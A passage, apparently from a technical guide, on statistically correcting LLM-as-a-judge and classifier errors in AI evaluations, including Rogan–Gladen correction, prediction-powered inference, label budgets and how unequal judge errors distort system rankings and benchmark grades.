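| Validation texts resemble the training texts | Retrain the classifier without one source, topic or set of templates, and test it on what was left out | Recall and specificity barely change |
| Generator and judge share data | Have people label outputs from related and unrelated systems | The judge's error rates are similar for both |
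| The judge helped to select the outputs | Have people label the top-scored outputs in a separate set | True quality does not fall at the highest scores |
| The judge copied a teacher's mistakes | Compare the judge and its teacher with new human labels | They share few more errors than two unrelated judges do |

For the test of selection, people should label outputs from the same search the researcher plans to use. Labelling the best of 10 reveals little about errors that appear only in the best of 1,000. By checking 100 flagged outputs, the researcher can estimate the classifier's precision on them to within about 10 points, which is enough to detect a problem as large as the one in the example.

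Retraining without a source takes little compute for Fomin's simple classifiers, but it takes a lot for a large model and is impossible if the model's developers have not released the training data. The usual substitute is to test the classifier on newly written texts. These need to be about as difficult as the old ones, or the comparison will have the same ambiguity as Young's. Fomin also warns that leaving out a dataset can understate the problem if the remaining datasets were built in the same way, because the classifier will still have seen similar texts.

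## Can a small human sample correct the reported rate?

A researcher who knows a judge's recall and specificity can convert its reported rate into an estimate of the true rate. Collecting the terms in the earlier equation for the reported rate gives

reported rate = J × true rate + (1 − specificity),

and solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / J.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers. The correction subtracts the judge's false positive rate from the reported rate, then divides by Youden's J to undo the shrinkage that the judge's errors cause.

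The judge in the running example has a recall of 0.80, a specificity of 0.90 and a J of 0.70. Its reported rate on the pool of 10,000 texts was 11.4%. The correction gives (0.114 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.02, which is the true rate.

### The uncertainty of the corrected rate

The example works perfectly because it uses the judge's exact error rates, but in practice researchers have only estimates of them. With n texts graded by the judge, and m₁ positives and m₀ negatives labelled by people, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

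variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − r)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + r² × recall × (1 − recall)/m₁] / J²,

where q is the reported rate and r is the corrected rate.

The validation sample in the running example has 100 positives and 200 negatives. The standard error is therefore 0.030, and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 7.9% once negative values are cut off. Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustment gives an interval of 0 to 7.2%.

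Nearly 98% of this variance comes from the specificity. The false positive rate estimated from 200 labelled negatives is 10%, give or take about 4 points. If the true rate were 11.4%, all the flagged texts could be false alarms. Running the judge on more texts would hardly narrow the interval around the corrected rate. Narrowing it to 2 points on each side would take about 2,150 labelled negatives.

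The researcher could instead ignore the judge and have people label 300 random texts from the new pool. The labelers would find about six positives, which gives an interval of 0.9% to 4.3%, much narrower than the corrected judge's interval.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming both use the same number of randomly chosen labels and the judge has an unlimited supply of texts. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85. Even at 0.90, the correction is better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. By the same formula, the correction is never better for the judge in the running example, and at best it ties with human labels alone, when 43% of texts are positive. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none met the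 condition for the correction to be better. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

A researcher who can choose how many positives and negatives to include may do slightly better. Lee and colleagues recommend

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − recall)],

using error rates from a small pilot sample. For the running example, this means 254 negatives and 46 positives, which lowers the top of the unadjusted interval from 7.9% to 7.3%. The positives would have to come from an existing collection, because finding 46 of them in the new pool would take about 2,300 random labels.

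The correction can also make a good estimate worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that epidemiologists have known this since at least 2003, and recommends checking J before trusting a corrected figure. When a third of the texts are positive, the example judge's reported rate is right and the correction only adds noise. With 300 random labels, the uncorrected rate has a smaller typical error than the corrected one when the true rate is between about 24% and 43%.

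*Counting the Uncounted* applied the correction only to police reports that had passed its first filter, 78% of which were positive. Among all the reports, the true rate was near one in a thousand, so even a tiny false positive rate would have produced more false alarms than real cases.

A judge that flags almost nothing causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge with a recall of about 0.2 in a system that handles customer transactions. If such a judge flags no failures, the formula cannot show whether there were none or the judge missed them all. The recall must also refer to the same unit as the reported rate. The study measured recall per type of failure but the reported rate per conversation turn, so it treats its corrected figures as rough orders of magnitude.

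### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, as Schwinn and colleagues did with attack success rates. The number of flagged texts cancels:

reported rate × precision = (TP + FP) / all texts × TP / (TP + FP) = TP / all texts.

Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision gives recall × true rate, which leaves out the positives that the judge missed. In the pool of 10,000, the reported rate is 0.114 and the precision is 0.14, so this shortcut gives 1.6% instead of the true rate of 2%.

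The error is much larger if the precision comes from a sample with a different true rate. The example judge had a precision of 0.80 on its validation sample, where a third of the texts were positive. Multiplying its reported rate of 11.4% by that precision gives an estimate of 9.1% for a pool in which only 2% of texts are positive. Dividing by recall does not correct this, because recall was also 0.80 on that sample, which returns the estimate to 11.4%.

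The shortcut can be useful if precision is measured in the new pool. If people label 300 of the 1,140 flagged texts, chosen at random, the estimated share of the pool that is both flagged and truly positive is about 1.6%, with an interval of 1.2% to 2.0%. This is a good lower bound on the true rate. Dividing it by the recall of 0.80 from the old validation sample gives 2.0%, with an interval of about 1.4% to 2.6%. This estimate assumes that the judge's recall is the same in the new pool, but it doesn't assume the same of specificity, which causes most of the uncertainty in the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

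To avoid relying on the old recall, a researcher can have people label some unflagged texts too and weight the two groups by their size, as in the earlier sampling example. The complete formula is

true rate = precision × reported rate + (share of positives among unflagged texts) × (1 − reported rate).

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge without estimating its recall or specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It requires human labels on a random sample of the texts being counted, and works as follows:

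1. Run the judge on all the texts.
2. Have people label the random sample.
3. On that sample, subtract the judge's rate from the human rate.
4. Add this difference to the judge's rate on the remaining texts.

Suppose people label 300 of the 10,000 texts and happen to find eight positives, or 2.7%. The judge flags 13.3% of the same 300 texts and 11.3% of the other 9,700. PPI estimates the true rate as 11.3 + (2.7 − 13.3), or 0.7%.

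The estimate is right on average, but here it is further from the true 2% than the human figure. PPI++ reduces this noise by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other texts − judge's rate on the sample).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human rate alone. The judge flagged more texts in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many positives, so PPI++ lowers the human rate a little. How much depends on how informative the judge's labels are. The best weight is

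λ = [covariance of the human and judge labels / variance of the judge's labels] × n / (n + m),

where m is the number of texts labelled by people and n is the number labelled only by the judge. For this pool λ is 0.13, and the estimate is 2.7 − 0.13 × 2.0, or 2.4%.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance possible under random labelling. With that weight, PPI++ is equivalent to the complete formula above, with precision and the share of missed positives both estimated from the random sample.

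The table applies their variance formulas to the judge in the running example, with human labels for 300 randomly chosen texts and none for the other 9,700. Each figure is the approximate 95% margin of error in percentage points.

| Method | True rate 33% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.3 | ±1.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.6 | ±5.0 |
| PPI | ±4.2 | ±3.5 |
| PPI++ | ±3.9 | ±1.5 |

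PPI++ helps considerably when a third of the texts are positive. When 2% are positive, it barely improves on using the human labels alone, while Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI both do much worse than those labels.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on about 1,400 human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. PPI++ was clearly the better correction, but judges this weak added little to the human votes. Each comparison had 41 to 49 human labels, which alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula.

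### Old labels or new ones?

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because, unlike PPI, it remains valid when the true rate differs between the validation sample and the texts being counted. If a researcher used the old 300 texts, a third of them positive, to correct the judge's reported rate of 11.4% on the new pool, Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 2%. PPI would leave the 11.4% unchanged, because the judge and people marked the same share of the old texts as positive. PPI++ would do even worse, at about 18%, because it starts from the human rate on the old texts.

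This advantage depends on the judge's recall and specificity staying the same, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they may not if the style or length of the answers changes. When the true rate is low, a small change matters a great deal. If the false positive rate of the judge in the running example rose from 10% to 15% on the new pool, the reported rate would be 16.3%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates would give 9%.

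Given its error rates on JailbreakBench's texts, HarmBench's classifier would report a rate of about 49%, compared with a true rate of 37%. Correcting the reported rate with the error rates from HarmBench's own labeled texts gives 41%. This removes about two thirds of the error, even though both error rates differ between the two sets of texts.

Chen and colleagues assume that the human-labelled texts are a random sample of the texts being counted, and leave changes between the two sets to future work. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which labels a researcher has. PPI++ is the better choice when there are fresh random labels from the new pool, and it makes no assumption about the judge's error rates. If a researcher has only old labels, Rogan–Gladen is more defensible, but its interval does not account for the risk that the judge's error rates have changed.

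### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on this kind of correction for yes-or-no scores, where a model's true score is the share of its outputs that people mark as correct, preferred or safe. If a method is unbiased, treats the judge as a black box and uses randomly chosen labelled texts, its variance can't be lower than that of PPI++ with the best weight.

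The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and judge labels. However many texts the judge labels, PPI++ is at most as precise as human labelling with

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels. Dorner and colleagues' main theorem says that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's true score. A judge can then at best double the value of the human labels. They had in mind new models that are better at a task than the older model judging them.

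In a safety test, the condition has a simpler meaning. The model's score is the share of safe answers, so it falls short of 100% by (TP + FN) / all texts, where the harmful answers are the positives. The judge's agreement falls short by (FP + FN) / all texts. Agreement is therefore no higher than the score exactly when there are at least as many false positives as true positives, which means a precision of 0.5 or less. The squared correlation is

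ρ² = J × (precision − share of positives among unflagged texts).

J is at most 1, so for a judge that is better than guessing, ρ² cannot exceed the precision. If at most half of the flagged answers are really harmful, using the judge can at best halve the number of answers that people need to label.

Many safety tests of well-behaved models are probably in this range, because false alarms easily outnumber real cases when harmful answers are rare. At a true rate of 2%, the judge in the running example has a precision of 0.14 and a ρ² of 0.095, so 300 human labels combined with the judge are worth about 330 labels alone. At 33%, its precision is 0.80 and the theorem doesn't apply, but ρ² is 0.49, so the judge still doesn't quite double the value of the labels.

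Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings in labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The savings factor stayed below two, often far below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the models they grade, and the theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the graded model's.

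The savings can be larger if judging is easier than the task. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to 2/ε. For a judge that errs on 10% of texts and a model that fails on 30%, the savings could in principle reach a factor of six. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels also helped. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the savings factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate on MMLU, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

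#### Why high agreement is not enough

High agreement with people doesn't ensure that a judge's reported rate is accurate or that its labels are useful. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of texts, its errors may all go in one direction, making the reported rate ten percentage points too high or too low. When positives are rare, a judge that flags texts at random can also reach 90% agreement, and even report the right rate on average, but its labels don't reduce the amount of human labelling needed.

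Dorner and colleagues show how such errors can disturb a ranking. They scored each model on MMLU by how often its answer matched a judge model's, then compared the resulting ranking with the one based on the correct answers. The judges were GPT-4, which answered 84% of the questions correctly, and Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% correctly.

| Judge | Accuracy on MMLU | Models ranked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
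| GPT-4 | 84% | GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and invented versions of Claude with 5 or 10 points of wrong answers corrected | ranking heavily disturbed |
| Llama 3 70B | 79% | the ten best models on the HELM leaderboard in July 2024 | ranking heavily disturbed |

In both comparisons the judge was also one of the competitors, and a model graded against its own answers gets a perfect score. Rankings can also be wrong when the judge grades only other models. For yes-or-no questions, Dorner and colleagues prove that if every evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right, the judge exactly reverses their true order. Such a model can differ from the judge only by correcting one of its mistakes, and the judge marks each correction as an error.

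Without further assumptions about the errors, the reported ranking of two models is certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than twice the judge's disagreement rate. At 84% agreement, the gap must exceed 32 points. If the models are a point or two apart, agreement would have to be above 99% for each.

### How many human labels to collect

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same arithmetic into a planning rule. A researcher first decides how many human labels, n\*, would be enough without a judge. If the judge labels N texts in total and ρ² is known from a pilot study, the number of human labels needed is

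n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n\* − ρ²/N).

In Kim's example, n\* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70. With 2,000 judge labels, 65 human labels are enough. Adding more judge labels soon stops helping, because the number of human labels needed can never fall below n\* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. A ρ² of 0.70 also requires a very good judge. If half the texts are positive and recall equals specificity, both must be about 0.92.

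Suppose the judge in the running example labels 10,000 texts. To estimate the positive rate as precisely as 300 human labels would alone, its labels have to be combined with 156 human labels if a third of the texts are positive, or 273 if 2% are. The human labels have to come from a random sample of the texts being counted.

Kim warns that a pilot study can overestimate ρ², so it is safer to plan for a lower value. If ρ² in the example were really 0.50, the 65 labels would be worth about 126 instead of the intended 200. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests a rule of thumb based on simulations: a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the running example passes this test when a third of the texts are positive but fails it when 2% are, even though its recall and specificity are the same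 in both cases.

Very small samples also make it difficult to estimate PPI++'s weight. Arawjo's software, evalstats, moves the estimated weight towards a more stable value and allows for the uncertainty in that estimate. It gives no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

People should label more of the kinds of text on which the judge is worse. Kim considers two groups of 500 texts, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 human labels takes at least 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is small. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%. A bad split can about double the number of labels needed. Taking 150 from the group where the judge is better and 45 from the other gives only the same precision as the best split.

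### Correcting a study of AI reviewers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used the Rogan–Gladen correction to measure how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. They collected human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and split each review into single criticisms. The resulting 65,704 pairs of criticisms were too many for people to compare, so GPT-5.4 labelled each pair as similar or not.

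In the validation sample of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the 94 others as similar, for a recall of 0.871, a specificity of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.91. The table shows the effect of the correction on pairs from different reviewers of the same paper.

| Pair | Reported as similar | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
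| One human, one AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the human figure but hardly changes the AI one, because a false positive rate of 3.2% is a much larger part of a small reported rate. Multiplying by the judge's precision of 0.95 would have lowered the human figure only to 5.7%. That precision is too high to use here because it was measured on validation pairs, 43% of which were similar, a far larger share than the human figure.

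AI reviewers repeat each other more than human reviewers do, with or without the correction. The size of the difference is much less certain, since the overlap is about six times as large using the corrected rates and about three and a half times using the uncorrected ones. The human estimate also depends heavily on the three false positives. With five, the estimate would have been 0.8% instead of 3.4%.

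The intervals allow for this sampling error, but not for differences in the judge's error rates between the validation sample and the full set. The validation sample contained only AI–AI and AI–human pairs, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the error rates also apply to pairs of human criticisms. The sample may also have been harder to judge than the full set. In 29% of its dissimilar pairs, the reviewers criticised the same part of the paper for different reasons, compared with about 9% of the dissimilar human pairs in the corrected results. If GPT-5.4 makes most of its false positives on such pairs, the correction subtracts too much and the human overlap is higher than 3.4%.

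A random sample of human pairs would avoid both problems. If 3.4% of human pairs are similar, labelling 164 of them would estimate that rate with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, without the automatic judge. The margin would be slightly wider if pairs from the same paper tend to be alike. This estimate would be at least as precise as the corrected figure.

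## Can an imperfect judge still rank systems correctly?

In the study of AI reviewers, correcting the judge's errors changed the size of the difference between AI and human reviewers but not its direction, and researchers often need to know only the direction.

### When every system gets the same errors

Collot and colleagues showed that if a judge is better than guessing and has the same recall and specificity on every system, true differences shrink by the factor J but keep their sign. With the running example's judge, true rates of 2% and 10% become reported rates of 11.4% and 17.0%. The gap falls from 8 points to 5.6, and the ratio falls from 5 to about 1.5.

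A smaller gap takes more texts to detect. The number needed is roughly proportional to the variance of the labels divided by the square of the gap, so a J of 0.70 alone doubles it (1/0.70² = 2.04). When positives are rare, false positives also make the labels more variable. For true rates of 2% and 10%, they increase the variance by a factor of 2.2, and detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 605 texts per system with this judge, compared with about 135 with perfect labels. For true rates of 30% and 40%, the variance hardly changes, and the judge needs only about twice as many texts as perfect labels would.

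Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, trained a BERT classifier to find notes of conversations about the goals of a patient's care, which were the outcome measured in a trial of 2,512 patients. On 159 patients its best F1 was 0.82, with a recall of 82.5% and a specificity of 89.2%, for a J of 0.72. With perfect labels the trial could detect a difference of 5.4 points between its two arms, but with the classifier alone the difference had to be 7.6 points. Detecting the smaller difference with the classifier alone would take about twice as many patients, and extra patients are usually harder to add than extra texts. The team decided to have people check the passages that the classifier flagged, which removes the false positives and reduces power only slightly.

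Epidemiologists call errors with equal rates in both groups non-differential misclassification. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* says that such errors in recording who was exposed usually shrink an effect towards zero, with some exceptions. Random assignment makes equal error rates more plausible in a trial but doesn't guarantee them. In the 2,512-patient trial, doctors in one arm received prompts for these conversations, and the prompts could have changed how those doctors wrote the conversations up.

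### When the errors differ

Texts from two language models can differ in style far more than the records of two groups of patients do. Suppose systems A and B both have a true rate of 10%, but B's style raises the judge's false positive rate from 10% to 15%. The judge then reports 17.0% for A and 21.5% for B. Grading more texts doesn't remove this false difference and makes it look more certain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 8 points with 1,000 texts per system, and from 3.4 to 5.6 points with 10,000.

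For any pair of systems, with each difference taken as B minus A,

reported difference = J on A × true difference + B's true rate × difference in recall + (1 − B's true rate) × difference in false positive rate.

When positives are rare, a difference in the judge's false positive rate between two systems changes the gap between their measured rates by nearly the same amount, while a difference in recall has little effect. Here, B would look worse than A unless its true rate were below 3.1%, less than a third of A's.

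Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which the usual summary scores don't reveal that a judge reports a false difference between two systems. Both systems have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right on 80% of each system's responses, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. F1 is 0.79 on the first and 0.82 on the second, and Youden's J is 0.60 on both.

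They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harmful answers, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Comparisons between attack methods carry the same risk, because some methods produce more of the garbled or invented replies that judges wrongly count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method, which studies rarely do.

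The success rates being compared must also measure the same thing. One criticised comparison gave a new method a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new method's rate was based on the best-scoring of 392 responses to each request, while the older method's was based on a single response, so the comparison would have favoured the new method even with a perfect judge.

### A confident answer with the wrong sign

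Fiedler measured how unequal errors affect a comparison whose true answer is known. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. A judge saw each model's reasoning without the final letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, so the positives here are correct answers. A third of the questions served as the validation sample, about 430 in mathematics and 239 in biology.

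The table gives results for Gemma 4 31B, one of the two judges. Accuracy differences are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| True difference in accuracy | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Reported by the judge | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
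| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates used for both | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but the judge scored it well below Qwen. The judge accepted 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, so it was harsher on the model from its own family. The other judge, Mistral Large, also ranked the two models in the wrong order.

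Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates made matters worse. When two systems share one set of error rates, the specificity cancels and the Rogan–Gladen comparison reduces to

corrected difference = reported difference / J.

As long as J is positive, this formula can't change the sign of the difference. It can only enlarge it, as it does here from 11.5 points to 21.8. Switching to PPI++ with shared labels doesn't help, because the two methods then become identical, as Fiedler proves.

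Using separate labels for each model removed the confident error, but both correction methods still had problems. Because J was only 0.18, the Rogan–Gladen interval was almost 100 points wide. With both judges, PPI++ gave the right sign but overstated the difference, and its interval missed the true value. Both PPI++ estimates used the same labelled questions, so an unlucky split may explain part of this.

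In simulations, Fiedler set the true difference between the systems at 5 points and varied J and how much it differed between them. When J was 0.3 on one system and 0.6 on the other, the correction with shared error rates was further from the true difference than the uncorrected comparison, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Intervals from PPI++ with separate labels contained it close to the intended 95% of the time throughout.

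Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. J should be large enough on each system to give a stable estimate, and if both systems are corrected with the same error rates, the interval for the difference in J between them should include zero. Both checks would have given a warning in biology, where the difference in J was −0.35, with an interval of −0.51 to −0.19. In mathematics, the difference was −0.03 and the interval included zero, but the shared correction still turned a near-tie into a clear lead for Qwen. Fiedler therefore treats passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the comparison.

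The check on J can also miss differences in recall and specificity that offset each other. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, J is identical and the reported rates are 14 points apart, so the check would find nothing wrong. Something similar happened on MMLU-Pro's engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower on Gemma 3's answers (0.64) than on Qwen's (0.80), but its recall was slightly higher on Gemma 3's, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Its verdicts gave Gemma 3 a lead of 9.3 points when the true lead was 1.2. Comparing recall and specificity separately would have detected the problem.

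### Weak judges with useful rankings

The evidence that imperfect judges can rank systems correctly comes from experiments in which the errors were fairly even. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 judges on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, which people almost always mark the same way. All the models are now old. The table shows five of the judges, and its last two columns are calculated from the published scores. Agreement is Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

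| Judge | Agreement with people | Error in the nine scores (points) | Pairs of models in the same order as people's (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | +1.0 to +7.5 | 34 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | −4.3 to +2.5 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | +4.8 to +18.3 | 33 |
| Phrase matching | 0.64 | −21.5 to −10.3 | 35 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | −15.5 to +17.3 | 29 |

Phrase matching, which only checks whether a listed answer appears in the response, had the largest errors of the first four but ranked the models most accurately. It scored every model too low, by 18% to 30% of the model's true score. Llama 3 70B's scores were within 3.5 points of the human scores for eight models but 7.5 points too high for the ninth, Llama 2 13B Chat. Gemma 2B overrated some models and underrated others, and its ranking was the least accurate.

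The ranking was also fairly easy, because people's scores ranged from 56% to 91.5% and most pairs of systems were far apart. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo both reversed the same two pairs, and people had separated one pair by only half a point. The other reversal is more worrying. People scored Mistral 7B Instruct about four points above Llama 2 13B Chat, but Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral 7B and phrase matching all put it below, so checking one of these judges against another would not have revealed the mistake.

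Judges can also rank systems well even when they agree poorly with people on single texts. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had kappas of 0.27 and 0.30 against single human votes, but each picked the same winner as the votes on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems where the votes had a clear winner. On those 22 pairs, 25 of their verdicts were enough for a stable result, whereas eight of the 23 pairs needed at least 50 human votes.

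GPT-6 Luna, the worst of the five judges, failed to settle on the voters' choice for 16 of the 23 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. It scored Anthropic's systems about 25 points higher than the voters did, and more verdicts can't remove that preference. The study ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to its poor results.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, explain that biased automatic scores can compare systems more accurately than unbiased human ratings because a small number of human ratings is noisier. In machine translation, they found that automatic scores did better when there were few human judgments or when the systems were close in quality.

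A judge can lose its advantage in ranking close systems if its bias differs between them. Suppose A's true rate is 10% and B's is 12%. With 100 human labels per system, people rank them correctly about 67% of the time. The running example's judge, grading 10,000 texts from each, ranks them correctly more than 99% of the time if its error rates are the same for both. But if its false positive rate is 1.6 points higher on A, the reported difference disappears, and a larger difference in false positive rates reverses the order.

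A pooled validation sample hides such gaps, so *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on the ranking itself. It averages each judge's scores for every system and compares the resulting ranking with one based on human judgments. This measures what a leaderboard needs, but only for the systems tested, and a judge could still misrank a new model with an unusual style.

### Grading against a fixed reference

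*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* grades systems mainly by relative performance, and its judge made large errors on the validation texts. MLCommons divides each system's reported unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference system. A ratio of up to 0.5 is graded "Very Good", below 1.5 "Good", below 3 "Fair", and 3 or above "Poor". "Excellent" requires an absolute unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. MLCommons argues that the judge was "sufficiently stable to support relative grading", since errors common to all systems should partly cancel.

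Dividing every rate by the same reference doesn't change the ranking. The ranking is still reliable only if the judge's error rates are similar across systems.

The grades depend on a stronger assumption. A ratio cancels errors that multiply every rate by the same factor. For example, a judge with a recall of 0.80 and no false positives multiplies every rate by 0.80. False positives add a similar amount to each rate, which pulls the ratios towards 1. The next table uses the running example's judge and a reference system with a true rate of 5% and a reported rate of 13.5%.

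| True rate | True ratio | Correct grade | Reported ratio | Reported grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | Very Good | 0.79 | Good |
| 5% | 1.0 | Good | 1.00 | Good |
| 12% | 2.4 | Fair | 1.36 | Good |
| 20% | 4.0 | Poor | 1.78 | Fair |

The systems are still ranked correctly, but three with very different true rates get the same grade. No system could get "Very Good", because even one that never gave a harmful answer would have a ratio of 0.74. For the grades to be right, the false positive rate must be small compared with the rates being graded. The benchmark's false positive rate on ordinary prompts is at most about 11%, but the average reported rate on those prompts is also about 11%, so we can't tell from the published figures whether it is small enough.

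MLCommons acknowledges that the judge's errors may vary with the system, the type of attack, and the length and format of the response, and that relative grading doesn't correct for these differences. This is a practical concern because Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all had lower unsafe rates under attack than on ordinary prompts. The systems may have detected the attacks or failed to parse the altered prompts, or the judge may have misclassified their responses. MLCommons can't yet tell which, partly because it has only about 72 human-labelled responses per system on average, too few to estimate a precise error rate for each system.

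### Checking each system with a few hundred labels

The obvious check is to have people label random texts from each system and compare the judge's recall and specificity between systems. The systems should have answered the same prompts, and the annotators should not see which system wrote a text. With 150 texts from each of two systems, A and B, and 10% of them truly positive, each system would have about 15 positives and 135 negatives. The table shows how often a standard test would detect that the judge's false positive rate is higher on B than on A, if its rate on A is 10%.

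| False positive rate on B | False difference in reported rates | Detected with 150 texts per system | Detected with 400 texts per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.5 points | 24% | 53% |
| 20% | 9.0 points | 64% | 97% |
| 25% | 13.5 points | 91% | nearly always |

Recall would be much less certain, with a margin of error of almost 30 points on the difference between the systems. Fiedler had 239 to 430 labels per model, which left margins of 0.11 to 0.17 on the difference in J. If a difference of 0.11 came entirely from specificity, it would shift a reported rate by about 10 points when 10% of texts are positive. A test that finds no difference in the judge's error rates is therefore only weak evidence that a 5-point lead is real.

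When positives are rare, the same 300 labels are more useful on flagged texts, where all the false positives are. The researcher labels 150 randomly chosen flagged texts from each system, then multiplies the judge's precision on each system by that system's reported rate. This gives the share of texts that are both flagged and truly positive. In the example of two systems with true rates of 10%, precision is 0.47 on A and 0.37 on B, and the share is 8% for each. If the judge has graded 10,000 texts per system, the margin on the difference is about 2 points, which is precise enough to show that the reported lead of 4.5 points came from false positives.

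This check can't detect a difference in recall. If both systems had a true rate of 10%, but the judge found 80% of A's positives and only 60% of B's, the two shares would be 8% and 6%, and B would look safer than A. Also labelling 150 unflagged texts from each system would cover the missed positives, but each group would contain only about four of them. The total would rise to 600 labels, and the margin on the difference in true rates would be about 3.6 points, compared with 4.8 points from human labels alone on 300 random texts per system.

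Each system needs its own labels, so checking 150 flagged texts from each of nine systems takes 1,350 labels. Even if recall is the same on all nine, the order of any two systems remains uncertain when their corrected shares are within about 2 points of each other.
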